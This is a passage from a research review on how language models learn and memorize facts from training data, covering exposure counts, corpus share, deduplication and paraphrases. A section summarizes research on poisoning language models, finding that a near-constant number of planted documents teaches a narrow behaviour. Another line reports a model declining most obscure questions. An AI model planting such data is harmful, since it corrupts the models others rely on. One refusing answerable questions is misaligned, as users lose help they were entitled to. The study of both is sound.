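Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to real questions with the models' training data. For a question about the city where Dante was born, their software counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They called these the relevant documents.

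BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and just over 55% of those with about 10,000. Each tenfold increase in documents added roughly 10 points. The GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who answered a similar set of questions with the source text in front of them did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did poorly on questions that had few.

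This is good evidence that the documents cause recall, although it probably overstates the effect. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the subject or only the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall. But the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, so a model can train on many documents about Dante without learning where he was born.

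### The same text, different models

Models trained on identical text can need very different numbers of exposures. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both the subject and the object of each fact. To test a fact, they gave the model one statement for each possible answer and checked whether it assigned the highest probability to the true one. The models got 26% to 33% of facts right when the count was below 1,024, and 79% to 89% when it was higher.

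The researchers fitted the probability of a correct answer after x occurrences with the curve

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where a larger α means that the model learns more from each occurrence. Setting F to one half gives the number of occurrences at which a model should get half the facts right:

| Architecture | Smaller model (172 to 247 million parameters) | Larger model (355 to 432 million) |
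|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 840 | 320 |
| xLSTM | 710 | 280 |
| Mamba2 | 660 | 210 |
| LLaMA | 240 | 110 |

These figures are rough because the curve fits common facts poorly. For the larger LLaMA model, the curve gives 71% at 10,000 occurrences, but the model actually averaged 85% on facts that occur more than 1,024 times. Even so, the estimates differ almost eightfold between models trained on the same text.

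The advantage of the LLaMA design may depend on how the researchers trained the models. At 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li found instead that LLaMA models stored up to 1.3 times less knowledge than their GPT-2 models. They updated the GPT-2 design and tried several step sizes, whereas Christoph and colleagues used the same training settings for every architecture.

*LMEnt* also uses models trained only on Wikipedia, but counts mentions more carefully. Its software links each mention, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team", to a particular person, place or thing. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted recall better than either mentions of the subject alone or page views, a common measure of popularity.

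Among the *LMEnt* models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, larger models were better at recalling facts with at least 100 such passages, but size made little difference below that. Christoph and colleagues found that size helped with rarer facts and hardly at all with those above 1,000 occurrences. The two results are compatible because a larger model gains most on facts that a smaller one has partly learned. Christoph and colleagues' models already knew most of the common facts. The *LMEnt* models had to answer questions about mostly obscure subjects without answer options to choose from, so the rarest facts were probably out of reach at every size.

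Frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model learns and retains a particular fact. *LMEnt* groups facts by how many passages supported them in each interval between tests of the 1-billion-parameter model. In total, the model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 supporting passages in an interval and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000.

How a text refers to its subject may explain some of this. Among very common facts, those the model answered correctly came more often from passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. This is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model with names in place of pronouns.

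### Frequency in twelve languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. With all languages combined, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and its probability of recall was 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

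This close fit describes averages. To predict individual facts, Liu and colleagues chose a threshold for each language, the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. These thresholds correctly classified 60% to 84% of facts.

| Language | Best threshold, in documents | Correct predictions | Recalled facts below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
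| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The English and Arabic thresholds mark different points, so they don't show that a fact needs 32 times as many documents in Arabic as in English. In English, the model recalled only 7 facts below the threshold but failed on about 200 above it, so 108 documents is roughly where recall begins. In Arabic, practically all the facts the threshold misclassifies are ones the model recalled below it, so 3,485 documents is the point above which the model almost never fails. The low figures for French and Spanish are also unreliable. Many names are spelled the same in these languages as in English, so the counts mix languages, and the model can carry over some of what it learned from English text.

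The model's progress over time is harder to explain by the number of exposures alone. Its accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and barely improved over the next 350,000, although by the end it had seen about eight times as much text. Christoph and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on rarer facts levelled off early in training. If only the total number of exposures mattered, recall should have kept rising.

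### Why counts from real text run higher

Gaber and colleagues suggest that real facts may appear to take much longer to learn than invented ones partly because the counts for real facts include documents that never state the fact. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 relevant documents by hand and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some useful information, but not enough.

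It is unlikely to be the whole reason. If only a third of 10,000 documents state the fact, that is still about 3,300 statements, and BLOOM answered little more than half the questions at that point. Gaber and colleagues' far smaller model reached 96% after about 1,000.

The overcount may be worse for famous subjects, because most texts about them don't state the fact in question. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions and compared how well they recalled the names and the founding or opening years of places and institutions. For subjects with articles in 1 to 5 language editions of Wikipedia, the models got 30% of names and 26% of years right. For subjects with articles in 16 or more, they got 73% of names but only 47% of years. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge without giving the year it opened. Li concludes that recall depends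 on how many documents state the fact and clearly connect it to the right subject.

Shared names can obscure that connection for real people, a problem that an invented spice name like Arqous avoids. After adjusting for citation counts, Li found that models recognized 45% of computer scientists with distinctive names and 23% of those with common East Asian names.

A model also learns less from each exposure when much of the other training text is junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens junk, a model that saw the useful facts 100 times stored only a twentieth as much about them as it did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than after 100 exposures without junk, so the junk alone would raise the number of exposures needed from 100 to more than 1,000. When they added a special token to the start of every useful text, the model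 stored half as much after 100 exposures as it did without junk, rather than a twentieth. A web address at the start of each page could have the same effect, because a model can learn which sites contain facts worth storing.

The tests also differ. BLOOM had to write an answer that exactly matched an accepted one, while the models in the 2026 experiment chose from four options. Long gaps between exposures also make recall harder, because gains fade in the meantime.

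### Facts that appear only a few times on the web

A model is therefore unlikely to recall a fact that only a handful of web pages state, even if it trained on all of them. Li tested how far this still holds for models released up to mid-2026. The training data of the leading models is not public, so Li could not count exposures and instead sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity. On the most obscure level, the median model answered about 8% correctly and the best models 22% to 28%, partly by guessing. These scores are low partly because Li assigned questions to that level after a leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed them.

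Citations give a rough idea of how often the web mentions a researcher. Li asked models to name each computer scientist's field and one piece of work connected with that person. On average, models recognized 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. But at least 86% of models recognized researchers who were behind a very popular software tool or whose work has a Wikipedia page, whatever their citation count. Tutorials, course notes and documentation repeat the names of such tools and their makers, which probably gives models many more exposures than the original papers do.

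Larger models recall more of these obscure facts. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the average score over all seven levels. Newer training methods don't seem to have had the same effect. At a given size, open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 improved by an estimated 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

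Kandpal and colleagues estimated, by extending a straight line far beyond BLOOM's size, that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Li's results suggest that this figure may be much too high, because accuracy at a given level of obscurity follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. A straight line through the bottom of such a curve would miss the steep part. At the third level, accuracy rose from almost zero in models with under 1 billion parameters to as much as 97% in the largest open models. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, still describe failures on rarely stated knowledge as persistent despite the benefits of scale.

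A wrong or missing answer also doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% on Li's questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. But on the fifth level, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the time, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. Li counts refusals as failures, so Sonnet 4's lower score may partly reflect greater caution.

Developers can change whether a model can recall a fact by upsampling or deduplicating the texts that state it. They can also put the relevant text in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that adding a suitable Wikipedia paragraph greatly improved the answers of GPT-Neo models, especially about rare facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people also did.

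## Is it the number of copies that counts, or their share of the corpus?

The models that Gaber and colleagues trained on a corpus of 7.2 billion tokens recalled nearly every invented fact after about 1,000 exposures. Olmo 3's planned pretraining run has about 800 times as many tokens. If the number of exposures matters, 1,000 might be enough there too, but if the share of the corpus matters, a fact would need about 800,000.

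Experiments seem to give conflicting answers. In *Hubble*, models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through a larger corpus. Gu and colleagues found that a small model learned almost nothing from biographies that made up too small a share of its training text, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. But other researchers found that the number of planted documents needed to teach a model one narrow behaviour hardly changed as the corpus grew.

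### The same copies in a larger corpus

*Hubble* inserted book and Wikipedia passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into a filtered web corpus. It first removed web documents that already contained any of these texts, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies show how well a model handles such material without having seen it.

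In one study, researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts in each corpus. These texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, or about 17 insertions per batch in the smaller and 3.4 in the larger. On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when models were trained on the larger corpus.

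The number of copies alone does not determine memorization, but *Hubble* does not show that the share alone does. If only the share mattered, 80 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 16 in the smaller one. *Hubble* does not test this because it compares equal numbers of copies, not equal shares.

How many copies a text needs also depends on the kind of text and the test. These results are for models trained on the smaller corpus:

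- Given the preceding part of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied the next personal detail almost every time after 16 copies. Given only the person's name, it did much worse.
- The same model predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better after 4 copies, but only began to recite them after 16.
- On three sets of test questions, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy.
- After 64 copies of a chat log, the larger model could match a description of the speaker to the right username 34% of the time, where guessing would score 10%. The log itself never contained the description.

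The researchers also tested whether they could tell from the loss on a text that the model had trained on it. The table shows how often an inserted text had a lower loss than one the model had never seen, so 50% is chance. All these models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Books, 1B model | Books, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Test questions, 1B | Test questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
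| 1 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 54% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 56% | 65% | 52% | 63% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% | 70% | 90% | 58% | 86% |
| 64 | 73% | nearly 100% | 93% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

With 16 copies, the larger model did about as well as the smaller one did with 64, or better. So a model about seven times as large needed roughly a quarter as many copies to match it.

The inserted texts did not noticeably interfere with each other's memorization. Models trained with only one group, such as the biographies and chat logs, memorized it about as well as a model trained with all the groups.

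### When the copies appear

The timing of the copies can change memorization even when their number and their share of the whole corpus stay the same. The *Hubble* researchers trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization on their tests. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout.

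Checkpoints show the forgetting directly. For Wikipedia passages with 256 copies, the model's probability for the text rose as it trained on the copies, peaked around the last one, and then fell. *Position* reports that Pythia's developers had also expected models to memorize later text better but at first found no such effect.

The share may matter partly because models forget. Suppose a model forgets a text completely after training on 50 billion tokens of other material. If 256 copies are spread evenly over 100 billion tokens, 128 of them fall in the last 50 billion. If they are spread over 500 billion tokens, only about 26 do. When the corpus is much longer than the span the model remembers, the number of copies that still have an effect depends on their share. Real forgetting is gradual, so this example is a simplification.

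### Too small a share to learn

Gu and colleagues mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with educational web pages. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the wording varied between exposures. To test a fact, they gave the model the beginning of a sentence and accepted only the exact answer, so guessing would score 0.4%.

In one comparison, a model with 70 million parameters saw each biography about 400 times, but the amount of web text varied.

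| Biographies' share of training text | Web text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 billion tokens | 0.5% |
| 40% | 19 billion | 39.7% |
| 80% | 3 billion | 87.1% |

In three runs of 32 billion tokens each, accuracy was 0.8% at a 25% share of the corpus, 7.3% at 30% and 58.1% at 45%. The number of exposures was the same in all three runs, so it can't explain the difference.

To test whether the model just needed more training at lower shares, Gu and colleagues extended the run with a 20% share to 512 billion tokens. Accuracy stayed near zero, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times. For shares above 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew linearly as the share fell, but below that it grew exponentially or faster. At 25%, the training needed was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

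These shares are for the whole set of biographies, so at a share of 20%, each person's biography appeared about once every 160 million tokens. That interval seems too short for forgetting to be the explanation, since in the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, a slightly larger model's advantage on text it had seen was greatest about 150 million tokens after it saw the text.

Limited model capacity doesn't explain it either. The biographies contain about 15 million bits of information, and a model of this size can store roughly 140 million at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

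### The knapsack account

Gu and colleagues compare training to the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. A model can store only a limited amount of information, so the overall loss is lowest when it stores whatever reduces the loss most. Web text contains many things worth storing.

Suppose a fact with two equally likely answers comes up once every 100 million tokens. Storing the right answer takes one bit and saves one bit of loss per 100 million tokens. Suppose another bit could store a weak pattern in English that saves a hundredth of a bit on one token in every 100,000. That pattern saves 10 bits per 100 million tokens, so a small model does better to store the pattern. A larger model has room for all the patterns that save this much, and if the best one left saves only half a bit, the model does better to store the fact.

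The threshold frequency follows from the same comparison. Let r be the biographies' share of the training text and p the probability that a draw from the biographies contains a given fact. The fact's frequency in the whole corpus is f = r · p, and each bit used to store such facts lowers the overall loss by f.

For web text, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss falls with capacity M as a power law:

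L(M) = C + A · M^(−α)

Here C, A and α are constants. The slope of this curve gives the value of one more bit spent on web text. Web text makes up 1 − r of the training text, so that bit lowers the overall loss by

(1 − r) · α · A / M^(α+1)

A fact is worth storing only if f is greater than this amount. If the facts are a small part of the corpus, 1 − r is close to 1, and the threshold frequency is

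f ~ 1 / M^(α+1)

where ~ means "is proportional to". Facts that are equally frequent have the same value per bit. Below the threshold an ideal learner would store none of them, and once it had enough spare capacity above it, it would store them all. This is why accuracy rises so suddenly.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and together made up 1% of the training text. For each model size, they ranked the groups by frequency and used the frequency of the first group with an accuracy below 80% as the threshold. The threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. The formula predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on an α of 0.283 from the models' loss on web text.

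The measured and predicted exponents agree well for such a simple theory. Making the model ten times larger would divide the threshold by about 14 with the measured exponent and 19 with the predicted one. Both exponents are above 1, so the threshold falls by a larger factor than the model grows.

The evidence from real facts is less direct. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often the web mentions a subject. In three families of open models, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The relationship again roughly followed a power law, but its slope differed between families. Gu and colleagues expect less sudden transitions in real datasets, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

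### Learning more by discarding data

According to this account, a model can learn more from a dataset if developers discard part of it. If the dataset keeps the same share of the training text, each remaining fact appears more often and may pass the threshold. With S equally frequent facts, p is 1/S, so the share the dataset needs is proportional to S / M^(α+1) and halves when the number of facts is halved.

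Gu and colleagues tested this by training a model with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of text that included 1.28 million biographies. The biographies always made up 20% of the text. The exposures in the table are estimates based on the average length of a biography.

| Biographies kept | Exposures to each | Accuracy over all 1.28 million | Accuracy over those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
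| 1.28 million (all) | 50 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 39.8% | 71% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.5% | 94% |

Discarding 44% of the biographies, which left 720,000, raised accuracy measured on the full set from chance to almost 40%. Keeping 800,000 eliminated nearly all of this gain.

Training for longer did not have the same effect. When the researchers kept all the biographies and trained four times as long, each one also came up about 200 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. Raising the full set's share to 30% hardly changed accuracy on the biographies, while the average score on general tasks fell by 2 points.

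Stating a fact in fewer words can also raise its frequency. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues added short entries giving a person's name, birth date and occupation to a set of real Wikipedia biographies, without raising the set's share of the training text. The model learned up to 20 times as many facts.

### A narrow behaviour that takes a nearly constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many planted documents it takes to teach a model a narrow behaviour that ordinary text does not teach. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

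When Souly and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they increased the corpus in proportion to the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. But they also trained models of two sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of documents needed still hardly changed. In fine-tuning, the number stayed about the same even with a hundred times as much ordinary data.

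Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

Damage to a model's general quality is a different outcome, and researchers usually relate it to the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with models trained on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, and the exponent changed with model size and training progress. This comparison can't separate the effect of share from that of count, because each pair of models trained on the same number of tokens, so a larger share always meant more corrupted text.

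### Do the results really disagree?

Part of the disagreement disappears when we take model size into account. The number of exposures a fact needs to reach the threshold is the threshold frequency times the size of the corpus. With the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, that number is proportional to

(corpus size) / (model size)^1.152

If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the number needed even falls slightly. The table applies this formula to the other two sets of experiments. None of the papers tests this inference, which applies a law about facts to passages and behaviours.

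| Change | Copies needed under the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Hubble*: 5 times the corpus, same model | 5 times as many | Weaker memorization from the same number |
| *Hubble*: 7 times the model, same corpus | About a ninth | About a quarter, judging by the loss test |
| Souly and colleagues: 22 times the model and the corpus | About 0.6 times as many | About the same number |
| Souly and colleagues: 4 times the corpus, same model | 4 times as many | About the same number |

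The formula fits the first three rows fairly well, so a near-constant count across model sizes is compatible with a threshold share. The last row conflicts with the formula. A small effect of corpus size could have gone undetected in those runs, but probably not a fourfold one.

Forgetting might explain this remaining conflict. The runs in the last row used 6 to 24 billion tokens for the smaller model and 20 to 80 billion for the larger. Chang and colleagues estimated that a 1-billion-parameter model loses the gain from an exposure after about 40 billion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model after about 105 billion. If those estimates apply, most of the planted documents still had some effect when training ended, so their number would matter more than their spacing. The runs in *Hubble* were much longer, at 100 and 500 billion tokens, so the effect of many early copies would have faded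 by the end. This explanation is also a shaky inference, because estimates of how long models retain text differ widely.

The experiments also required models to store very different amounts of information. Gu and colleagues tested models on facts about hundreds of thousands of people, and learning one person's birthplace does not help with another's. The texts in *Hubble* were also mostly unrelated. By contrast, every document Souly and colleagues planted taught the same behaviour.

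In the knapsack account, a rule like this could have a much lower threshold than a fact. Storing a fact takes about as many bits as it saves each time the fact comes up. A rule that takes 50 bits to store and saves 500 bits on every planted document would save ten times as much per bit stored, so its threshold would be a tenth of a fact's. The planted documents might then have exceeded the threshold even in models where they made up less than 0.02% of the text. A lack of contradicting text can't explain the difference, since nothing on the web contradicted the invented biographies either.

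These inferences suggest that a text needs a large enough share of the corpus to be worth storing, and that the model must still remember enough of its copies. When the share is well above the threshold for storage and the corpus is short compared with the model's memory, the number of copies matters most. Below the threshold, more copies at the same share hardly help.

If this is right, the near-constant count may not hold for models that train on much more text for their size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was due to train on about 850 tokens per parameter, about 20 times the highest ratio that Souly and colleagues tried. Researchers could test this by inserting both separate facts and a single narrow behaviour into the same corpora, then varying only the amount of other text by a factor of a hundred or more. If there is a threshold share, the facts would stop being learnable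 beyond some point, at any number of copies, while the behaviour might remain learnable well past that point.

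## Does the same claim in different words count as repetition?

Deduplication software mostly compares strings. In the dam example, it can reduce the 90 reprints of the earthquake story to one copy. But if each site has a language model reword the story, all 90 versions remain, and the earthquake claim makes up 90% of the deduplicated reports instead of 9%.

Training on paraphrases helps a model recall the fact they share, but does little to help it recite any particular text.

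Developers can search for paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on training models to check claims, reports that MinHash missed paraphrased pairs, so its developers added a second pass that used embeddings. They removed any claim with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 to one they had already kept.

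SemDeDup does this for whole documents. It groups the embeddings into clusters to avoid comparing every pair, then removes documents that are too close to another in the same cluster. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a model for manufacturing text, ran MinHash and then SemDeDup on pages from FineWeb, which together removed about 80% of the documents. Many of those were probably ordinary copies, because FineWeb keeps duplicates from different crawls. Developers of large general corpora usually find duplicates by matching words. *FineWeb2* ran MinHash on each language separately, so it never compared a page with its translation.

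### When does a paraphrase act like a copy?

Kazdan and colleagues made altered versions of 1,000 educational web texts by translating them into Chinese, French and German, deleting 5% of the words, swapping 5% of the characters, or capitalizing every other letter. For models of various sizes, they then computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of each original and its altered versions, using pairs of unrelated English texts as the baseline.

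In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its altered version were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts. The gradients mainly reflected surface features such as language or capitalization. In more capable models, the gradients of the two versions were consistently more similar than those of unrelated texts. The same change occurred as a single model trained, and it took fewer steps in larger models.

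A corpus that is varied for a small model can therefore be repetitive for a large one. Kazdan and colleagues did not test free paraphrases within English, but the result probably extends to them because a translation changes nearly every token.

### Effective sample size

To estimate how much a model can learn from a corpus with repeated meanings, Kazdan and colleagues split the gradient of a document into three parts:

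g = μ + δ + ξ

Here μ is the average gradient over all documents, δ is the part that depends on the document's meaning, and ξ is the part that depends on its wording. ρ is the share of the variation around μ that comes from meaning. It is roughly the cosine similarity, after subtracting μ, between the gradients of two documents that say the same thing in different words. At ρ = 0 the two gradients have nothing in common beyond μ, and at ρ = 1 the documents act as exact copies.

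Suppose a model trains on n documents drawn at random from K equally common meanings. Two documents have the same meaning with probability 1/K, and if they do, their gradients overlap by ρ. Each document therefore has an expected total overlap of ρ(n − 1)/K with the n − 1 others. The effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated documents that would provide as much independent signal, is

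n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Suppose one million documents express 100,000 meanings. If ρ is 0.1, ρ(n − 1)/K is about 1, so the documents are worth about 1,000,000 / 2 = 500,000 independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, the term is about 8, and they are worth about 1,000,000 / 9, or 111,000. Both values of ρ are hypothetical.

| Documents, all drawn from 100,000 meanings | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.8 |
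|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 91,000 | 56,000 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 111,000 |
| 10 million | 909,000 | 123,000 |
| No limit | 1,000,000 | 125,000 |

The limit is K/ρ, so each meaning counts as at most 1/ρ independent documents, however often people reword it. That is 10 documents at ρ = 0.1 and 1.25 at ρ = 0.8.

In real corpora, some meanings are more common than others, so Kazdan and colleagues replace K with 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the documents. If one claim takes up 1% of the corpus and 99,999 others split the remaining 99% equally, K drops from 100,000 to about 9,100.

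A repeated claim can have a large influence even when the effective sample size is small, because the redundant documents move the parameters in the same direction and those movements add up. At fixed parameters, k exact copies contribute k times δ and k times the wording part ξ. With k paraphrases, the total for δ is the same, but the wording parts differ and partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of k. The table applies this to 1,000 documents, in units where one document's gradient has length 1 after subtracting μ.

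| 1,000 documents | Total push from meaning | Total push from wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, ρ = 0.1 | 316 | 949 |
| Paraphrases, ρ = 0.1 | 316 | 30 |
| Exact copies, ρ = 0.8 | 894 | 447 |
| Paraphrases, ρ = 0.8 | 894 | 14 |

By this reasoning, a reworded copy of a claim adds as much weight to the claim's meaning as an exact copy would, but much less to its wording. Kazdan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it depends on their simplified model. It also assumes that the documents have the same meaning throughout. Two long articles that each mention the cause of the dam's failure once would overlap much less in meaning.

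### How common are repeated meanings in cleaned corpora?

Kazdan and colleagues also computed embeddings for all 192 million documents in FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour, the document with the most similar embedding.

A document's nearest neighbour gets closer as the sample grows. If embeddings were spread evenly in d dimensions, the gap between the two (1 minus their cosine similarity) would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of documents. The measured gap followed a power law in samples of up to about a million documents. Above 10 million it shrank much faster, so close neighbours were more common than small samples would suggest. In Recycling-the-Web, a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, the faster shrinking began at about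 a tenth of that sample size.

The largest models recognize more semantic duplicates and train on corpora that contain more of them. However, texts with similar embeddings do not necessarily make the same claim. Two articles that blame the same dam failure on different causes could have very similar embeddings.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages for semantic duplicates of test problems. They counted a text as a duplicate if it posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the key to the solution. They used embeddings to find candidates and a language model to classify a sample of them. Even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

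Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did 76% of the harder problems from CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues then applied standard cleaning methods to the pairs they had found. MinHash combined with a search for shared runs of 13 words removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and almost none of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo 3 team's procedure removed 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs.

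Training on reworded test questions can raise accuracy, sometimes as much as training on exact copies. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, exact copies and reworded versions each raised accuracy by about 20 points, both on that half and on the half the model had not trained on. Texts that were only close in embedding hardly changed accuracy. On MBPP, a programming test, exact copies raised accuracy on the trained problems by 17 points, more than reworded versions did, but the reworded versions still added 7 points on the untrained problems. The gains on untrained questions mean that the model had also learned something about the type of problem, so these results are only indirect evidence about repeated claims.

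### What happens when a model trains on repeated meanings?

Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in. They drew training documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, returning each one to the pool so it could be drawn again. Their models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the larger ones trained on more text.

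Training on a small pool hardly affected the smallest models, but the larger the model, the further its loss rose above that of models trained on almost unlimited text. A developer who tested a small pool only on small models would have missed the problem. The researchers call exact repeats a worst-case substitute for semantic duplicates, and note that large models trained on real semantic duplicates may behave differently.

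They also fitted a formula for the extra loss, using the amount of computation and the pool size K. With the true K, its predictions were off by 0.77% on average. For real corpora nobody knows K, so they proposed estimating it from the average similarity of nearest neighbours. That average indicates the fraction q of a sample of N documents that have a partner with the same meaning, and then

K ≈ (N − 1) / (−log(1 − q))

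If half of 100,001 sampled documents had a partner, K would be about 144,000. Using estimated values of K raised the average error only to 0.90%. This was an easy case because an exact repeat always has a similarity of 1. For paraphrases, a developer would first have to measure the similarity of known pairs, such as texts and their translations.

### How much does an altered copy add to memorization?

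In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) studied memorization of exact wording. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and placed each original and nine altered copies in a public-domain book. They continued pretraining four small open models on 100 such books, then tested how well the models' loss distinguished the originals from similar passages left out of the books. Finally, they worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same result.

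The table gives the value of one altered copy for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. A value of 0.5 would mean that two altered copies add as much as one exact copy.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
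| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The other models gave similar results, with values from 0.60 to 0.65 for 10 plausible replacements and 0.13 to 0.19 for 50.

Memorization depended mostly on shared tokens rather than shared meaning. A passage with fifteen tokens replaced at random added more to memorization than the best paraphrase, even though such replacements can turn the passage into nonsense. Paraphrases also added more when they kept more of the original wording. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept an average of 73 of the 100 tokens, and Llama's kept 37.

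This is compatible with the finding that gradients from a text and its translation align, because a paraphrase with few of the original words can't teach a model those words, even if it teaches something about the claim. Shilov and colleagues also caution that meaning might matter more in larger models trained from scratch.

Near-copies are common even in cleaned corpora. Shilov and colleagues selected 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama. They estimated from 5% of the corpus that each passage also had about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits. Their experiments suggest that each altered version adds at least 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. If so, the altered versions together add more than twice as much as the exact copies. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.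 Removing repeated 50-token passages would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one variant with no more than four tokens replaced. About 10% had as many such variants as exact copies, so counting only exact copies misses about half the repetition of those sequences.

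### Varied wording makes a fact usable

A model can recite a fact perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed in 2023. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained models on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

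With one fixed biography per person, the model learned to predict the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy, but it could answer hardly any questions. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes over the biographies solved the problem. Changing the text solved it, with the same model and training settings.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One text | 9.7% |
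| One text, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
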